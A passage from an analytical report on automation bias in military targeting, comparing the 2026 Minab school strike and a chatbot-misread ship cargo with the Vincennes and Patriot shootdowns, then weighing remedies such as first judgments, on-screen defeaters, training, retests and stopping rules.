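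The standard format probably made the claim more convincing, because commanders assume that an analyst has weighed the sources behind a formatted report. Nothing in this report seems to have given the commander reason to doubt that. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding team, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's reading was wrong.

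CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made the claim up. That may be right, or the model may have misread an ambiguous entry for industrial equipment, as a hurried person could. An investigator would have to give the same documents to analysts working without a chatbot to see how many reached the same conclusion.

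### The Vincennes and the airliner

The two older cases have much fuller public records. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes recorded an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a type of identification code that airliners use. Crew members had reported that it was descending and transmitting a code associated with F-14s. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The military code may have come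 from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment set to query that location.

The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Someone in the control room had called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Officers on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat. The Sides is the closest any of these cases has to a comparison group, though its crew, unlike the captain's, wasn't in a gun battle.

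Kahn and colleagues simplify the case when they describe it as the rejection of a correct identification. Aegis supplied correct readings, but people had to work out what they meant, and military aircraft can transmit the same type of code as airliners. The large displays also didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare one altitude figure with the next.

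Some later analysts blame a change of track numbers. They say the airliner received a new number and its old one went to an American aircraft that was far away and descending. When the captain asked about the old number, his crew may have read him accurate figures for the wrong aircraft, in which case he didn't reject the system's data.

Historians also disagree about the captain's conduct. The commander of the Sides publicly said the Vincennes had been too aggressive, and journalists later showed that the ship had been inside Iranian waters, which the Navy's first public account left out. The captain maintained that he had acted to protect his ship. If the critics are right, an investigation would need to start before the airliner appeared on radar, because the crew was already in a fight that led them to expect an attack.

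### The Patriots and the friendly aircraft

In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have used. The Tornado also failed to respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because of a fault on board.

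The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and believed a missile was heading for them. Some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. There is no public record of anyone arguing at the time that the track was a friendly aircraft.

In April another false missile track led to the loss of an American F/A-18 and its pilot. By one account, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, the missiles then launched without a separate order to fire.

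A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned in training to trust the software. This supports Horowitz and Kahn's view that crews defaulted to the automated settings. The British inquiry identified a wider set of causes: the classification criteria, the training, the missing equipment and a fault in the Tornado itself.

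The label "over-reliance" may also be unfair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had one minute, no answer from the aircraft and no second source, so believing the software could have been reasonable even though the software was wrong. If so, the people who relied on it too much were those who had sent the crew into action with little else to go on.

### Mistakes investigators make

The painted walls and the pitch seem obvious once an investigator knows that the building in Minab was a school, so she needs to check how many of the other first-day targets had similar features. If 150 of 1,000 sites had new internal walls, a reviewer who questioned every new wall would have sent back 150 files. A pitch with children's play markings should be much rarer than a new wall on a naval base, so it is fairer to expect a reviewer to notice it. The investigator could test this by mixing the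 file with ordinary ones, as in the experiment described earlier, and seeing how often people who don't know the outcome notice the pitch.

The last person to approve a decision is the easiest to blame because their name is on the form. At Minab, several reviews had left the classification unchanged before the decision reached the commander. Disciplining him might satisfy the public but leave the 2019 remark in a tool that targeting staff couldn't see. A check at the last stage can still catch an error, as it did when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

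Summaries of the same report can assign blame differently. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) introduces the story by saying that an analyst misidentified the cargo, while the Hindustan Times attributes the mistake to the chatbot. The chatbot seems to have misidentified the cargo, and the analyst passed the error on. An investigator has to explain both steps, because a better chatbot wouldn't stop analysts from forwarding answers they haven't checked.

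Investigators can also blame a machine for errors in data that people supplied. In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) complains that early coverage of Minab centred on whether Claude had chosen the school, when the targeting ran on Maven. He is right that the chatbot drew attention away from the larger system. Albergotti's sources go further and blame the people who built the target lists. That explains the wrong entry, but the software may still have contributed, because staff may have checked less if they believed Maven would catch such errors. Investigators should ask the staff what they thought the software did and who had told them so.

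Studying only failures makes it hard to tell what caused them. If reviewers spent less than a minute on eight of ten wrong strikes, that suggests haste was the cause only if they reviewed a smaller share of the successful strikes that quickly. The Defense Science Board task force on Patriot noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which created millions of chances for a battery to detect a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause some losses. Two shootdowns can't establish how often crews trusted the software too much, because nobody counted the times they correctly overruled it.

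The case of the Chinese ship has the same gap, because CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before but did not say how many reports prepared in the same way turned out to be right. More than 1.3 million personnel had used the Pentagon's own AI platform within five months, according to TechRadar, so even a low error rate could produce many false reports. A force could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of AI-assisted reports against their sources.

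The table sets the four cases against the six questions. The Patriot column covers only the Tornado.

| Question | Minab, 2026 | Chinese ship, 2026 | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system show? | A Revolutionary Guard site; **unknown** whether software ranked it | Nuclear weapons components on board | A climbing aircraft with a code that airliners use | An incoming anti-radiation missile |
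| What did it leave out? | The 2019 remark and the change of use | **Unknown**; the real cargo isn't public | On the large displays, whether the aircraft was climbing | The wider picture of the airspace |
| What could the person have checked? | Newer imagery and public listings | The intelligence behind the claim | Successive altitude readings | Little beyond the identification signal |
| Was there time? | Little in the final days, but years before that | Yes, since officials checked before the boarding | Less than four minutes | About one minute |
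| Did a dissenting reading exist? | Yes, in a tool with no link to the targeting database | **Unknown** before the late check | Yes, in the control room and on the Sides | None on public record |
| Would the decision have differed without the system? | **Unknown** | Probably, if analysts working by hand would have read the manifest correctly | **Unknown** | Probably, because the missile label prompted the crew to fire |

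## Correcting what the checks find

A correction has to fit the effect the check found. Retraining analysts won't help if the fault is in a database they can't change, and a remedy for one effect can make another worse.

| What the check found | Possible correction | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts accept wrong labels without looking | A first judgment before the label appears | Analysts type anything to reach the next screen |
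| Analysts see contrary evidence and follow the label anyway | A ground for doubt on the screen, or a question about their reasoning | Analysts learn to dismiss it |
| Officers reject sound recommendations | Evidence they can check for themselves | They approve faulty recommendations more readily too |
| The order or the default steers the choice | Random order, with nothing selected in advance | Staff lose a useful ranking |
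| The list lacks a serious option | A separate team that drafts alternatives | Planners leave the team out |
| Reviews are too short | Fewer cases per reviewer, or more reviewers | Urgent targets wait |
| Skills fade | Regular shifts without the software | Those shifts handle fewer cases |
| The file is out of date | A fresh check of the source record | The correction never reaches the main database |

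*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of accepting a wrong label. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without consulting the evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite having seen that evidence. A record of which sources an analyst opened helps to tell the two apart. If she accepted a planted crane as a launcher without enlarging the image, she needs a reason to look. If she enlarged it, saw the hook and still accepted the label, making her look again probably won't help.

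### Explanations

An explanation helps an analyst check a label if it directs her to evidence. If an AI labels an object a launcher "because of the lifting arm in frame 3," she can open frame 3 and see that the arm belongs to a crane. An explanation such as "because its features match known launchers" may sound as convincing, but it gives her no specific evidence to check.

Research outside the armed forces gives little reason to expect explanations to correct over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work in which explanations didn't consistently make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words behind the software's answer helped people correct their own mistakes but didn't help them resist wrong advice. Older studies found that explanations tend to increase trust in a system, which is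 harmful in a cell that already approves too many recommendations but could help in one that rejects sound ones.

This matters for interpreting the Israeli experiments, in which more detail removed soldiers' reluctance to approve strikes based on AI. The detail was a good remedy for aversion if soldiers used it to check the recommendation, but if it merely reassured them, it replaced one problem with another. A tester could find out which effect detail has by preparing sound and faulty strike files, each in a short and a detailed version, and comparing how often soldiers approve them. The approval rates below are invented.

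| | Short file | Detailed file, if officers use it to check | Detailed file, if it only reassures them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendation | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Faulty recommendation | 40% | 15% | 65% |

If every test file were sound, the tester would see approvals rise from 50 to 75 percent but couldn't tell why. She could also pad some files with true but irrelevant detail, such as the drone's serial number. If padding raises approvals as much as relevant evidence does, officers are responding to the amount of text.

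### An answer before the advice

Asking the analyst for a judgment before she sees the software's label makes her examine the image herself. It also shows her when she and the software disagree.

*To Trust or to Think* by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) is the best-known experiment on forcing steps of this kind, with 199 participants. One design asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply displaying an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who like effortful thinking benefited more than others.

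Other studies give less support for answering first. The re-arrest experiment showed no clear gain in accuracy from it, and Holbrook's participants usually deferred to the robot even after giving their own answer. Answering first may do little unless the evidence stays on the screen.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. By the rough estimate from the West Point counts, cadets who started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice only about half the time. A unit that starts asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's advice could wrongly approve fewer recommendations but wrongly reject more.

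At a minute each, first judgments on 5,000 nominations would take 83 of the ten reviewers' 120 working hours. A headquarters could require these judgments only where a mistake would probably kill bystanders. If that applied to 300 nominations a day, they would take five hours. Analysts who dislike the step may type "unknown" every time, so a supervisor should look for first answers entered in two seconds.

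### Friction on purpose

Friction here means deliberately interrupting people to make them reconsider advice before they act on it. A reflection machine does this by displaying questions. When an analyst is about to accept the label "launcher" for a truck, it might display "What else has this outline?" or "What would you expect to see if the truck were a crane?"

A defeater is a reason for doubt shown on the screen. An undercutting defeater is a reason to question the reliability of the data, such as "nobody has checked this entry since 2012". A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as "a business directory lists a primary school at this address". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they show the operator the contrary evidence. For an outdated building record, a date might work as well, since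 a reviewer with no other evidence would see from it that she needs a new image.

Both tools are still closer to proposals than to proven remedies. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* is a philosophical argument and doesn't test either one, though it cites early research suggesting that built-in reflection can strengthen users' critical abilities. Researchers are exploring reflection machines in medicine and public safety. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded related work in a programme called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions, which aims to bring out the unstated assumptions of both the person and the AI in a conversation.

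Reflection machines may create more automation bias than Jovchevski and colleagues expect. They expect little new bias because the machines ask questions instead of supplying facts, but a question can also imply a fact. "Have you considered why there are no guard vehicles?" implies that there are none. A machine that often asks about weapons and never about children also directs the analyst's attention, even if each question is neutral. Testers can check for this by randomly varying the questions, as they would vary the order of a list.

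The paper is more cautious about other limits. Reflection takes time, so it won't suit a decision that someone has to make within seconds. Operators may start answering compulsory questions without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the person wrote, but a language model and its user may adapt to each other over time until the questions no longer challenge the user. Too many defeaters can overload an operator or lead her to dismiss them all.

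### Training and accountability

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the cadet study as evidence that training works. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious, telling Defense One that the results suggest such training "could be effective". That is plausible, because the cadets' scores for AI knowledge were nearly twice the public's and West Point had chosen humans and machines as its academic theme for 2024–25.

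But cadets were not randomly assigned to that teaching, so the study can't separate the effect of West Point's teaching from differences that existed before they arrived. Horowitz also said that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the US military.

Job experience doesn't necessarily protect people either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of mammograms in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

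The armed forces could settle much of this by drawing lots for who takes a course first, then testing both groups with planted errors before the second group starts. Maven would offer plenty of participants, since it grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A half-day course for 50,000 new users would take 25,000 working days, which is a good reason to test first whether it helps.

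Changing what people are held accountable for may be easier. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a separate tracking task didn't help. A commander who judges reviewers by the number of nominations they process may therefore be holding them accountable for the wrong thing. Wrong refusals have to count as well as wrong approvals, or reviewers may refuse more nominations.

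### More time, more reviewers and unranked advice

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error made under an unreasonable workload isn't automation bias, and they count the hurried approvals reported from Lavender as such errors. A reviewer in that position needs fewer cases. Friction would be a poor remedy, because answering a question would use up the seconds she needs to look at the picture. At five minutes per nomination, the ten reviewers can handle 1,440 a day. With 5,000 coming in, the headquarters would need 35 reviewers or have to leave 3,560 waiting.

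Waiting has a military disadvantage, because a missile launcher that moves while staff are checking it may fire from somewhere else. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping US forces keep up the pace of strikes on Iran, and Harper reports that Stanley sees AI as a way to make better decisions faster.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that spending ten more minutes on each of 1,000 nominations would prevent five wrong strikes that would each have killed four civilians, saving 20 lives. If the delay also let ten launchers escape, and each went on to kill three people, 30 people would die as a result. But if the headquarters added the ten minutes only for buildings, it might still prevent four of the wrong strikes and save 16 lives, without letting any launcher escape.

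Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, similarly distinguishes between targets that forces find in combat and targets they planned in advance. A rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", she told Bloomberg, as quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But US planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and they would have lost surprise by spreading the first day's strikes over a week. That is a reason to strike quickly once the war starts, but staff can still check fixed sites before then. A commander short of time could also limit the first day's list to sites that staff have rechecked.

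Adding reviewers helps if they bring different evidence. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map the civilians around a target, estimate who is present and develop less dangerous ways to strike, so they might restore an option that the software left out. They can do so only if planners consult them. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that a decision to keep the group out of planning was one reason it didn't review the Minab site.

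Removing the recommendation is another option. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist without the automated advice.

Military staff can't always do without a ranking, however. A cell with 60 nominations and time to review 15 has to choose which ones to review. If 15 are urgent and a good ranking puts 12 of them in the top 15, a random order would put only about four there. The cell could use the ranking to choose which files to open, then hide the ranking while officers compare those files. Staff lose less when a default is removed. The form can require the same number of clicks for "engage" and "keep watching", with neither selected in advance.

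### What changed in Maven after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more open sources to see where civilians are and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

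The new flags are much like defeaters and address a real gap, but there is little public evidence that they work. A person familiar with the changes told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some anomalies, but we can't tell from this how many bad entries the software missed or how many sound ones it flagged. Neither The Yeshiva World nor 72news.ru, which relayed the same Bloomberg report through a Russian news agency, mentions a test of the changes. According to 72news.ru, some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab is still high.

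Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an outdated entry and an analyst removes the target from her list, the entry may mislead the next person who consults the database. Someone has to be responsible for each flag until the source record is corrected.

The flags could also encourage the habit that officials criticised at CENTCOM, where some staff expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. Suppose 100 entries are out of date and reviewers used to catch 50 of them. The new software flags 40, and staff correct them all. But reviewers now assume that entries without a flag are up to date, and catch only 6 of the other 60. That leaves 54 uncorrected, four more than before.

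To measure the effect of the new flags, a tester could take an isolated copy of the database and restore old classifications for 50 sites whose current use she knows, such as barracks that have become schools. She would mix them with 950 accurate entries and count how many of the 50 errors analysts catch with and without the flags.

Software also can't replace people who know how to verify a target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to check its intelligence. He said targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder. If he is right, some of the correction will take years of recruiting and practice.

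### The retest

A unit that scores badly will often do better next time even if nothing has changed. Suppose 12 cells each face 50 wrong recommendations, and every cell has a 20 percent chance of following each one. By luck alone, the worst cell will typically follow close to 30 percent of them. If the force sends only that cell on a course, its expected score on the next test is 20 percent even if the course taught it nothing. Retesting a few cells that scored equally badly but received no correction would show how much improvement to expect by chance.

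The retest needs new planted errors, including some of a kind the correction didn't cover. If a course used dusty images, the retest could include a school with an outdated classification, which will show whether analysts have learned to check evidence in general or only to distrust dusty images. A second retest after six months can show whether analysts have begun answering the on-screen questions out of habit.

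Testers also have to include correct recommendations that differ from the analysts' first judgments. If analysts now follow both correct and incorrect advice less often, they may only have become more cautious. In a cell whose problem was aversion to the AI's advice, analysts should accept correct advice more often without a similar increase for incorrect advice.

The commander should decide before the retest what result would restrict or end the system's use, since a headquarters that depends on the software will find reasons to excuse a poor score. Suppose she decides that analysts may give up a right first judgment for wrong advice in at most 10 percent of cases. With 100 independent trials, the rule could look like this:

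| Times analysts followed wrong advice | What the result supports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The true rate is very probably below 10 percent | Full use |
| 5 to 15 | It could be on either side | Restricted use and more trials |
| 16 or more | It is very probably above 10 percent | Withdrawal from this task until a new correction passes |

Under restricted use, the system might sort recorded footage but not nominate targets. The middle range is wide because 100 trials is a small sample. A cell with a true rate of 5 percent would fall in that range more than half the time, so a larger test may be less of a burden than months of restriction. The rule also needs a minimum rate for following correct advice, or a cell could pass by rejecting all advice.

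Before withdrawing the system, the commander should check whether the unaided group made more serious errors than the group using it. If so, switching it off would do harm, and a narrower restriction or a slower pace may be safer.

A stopping rule based on tests can take effect before anyone dies. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a rule triggered by grave civilian harm. It objects that nothing requires the Pentagon to respond to such harm by pausing, commissioning an independent audit and accounting publicly for what happened. A force could adopt both rules, because a cell may pass every retest and still strike a school for a reason the tests didn't cover.

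Either rule will be harder to apply as more work moves into the software. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal, permanently funded programme, and Harper reports that it is spreading to all commands. A headquarters that has never worked a shift without Maven could hardly risk switching it off in the middle of a war, so regular withdrawal tests also let staff practise obeying the rule.
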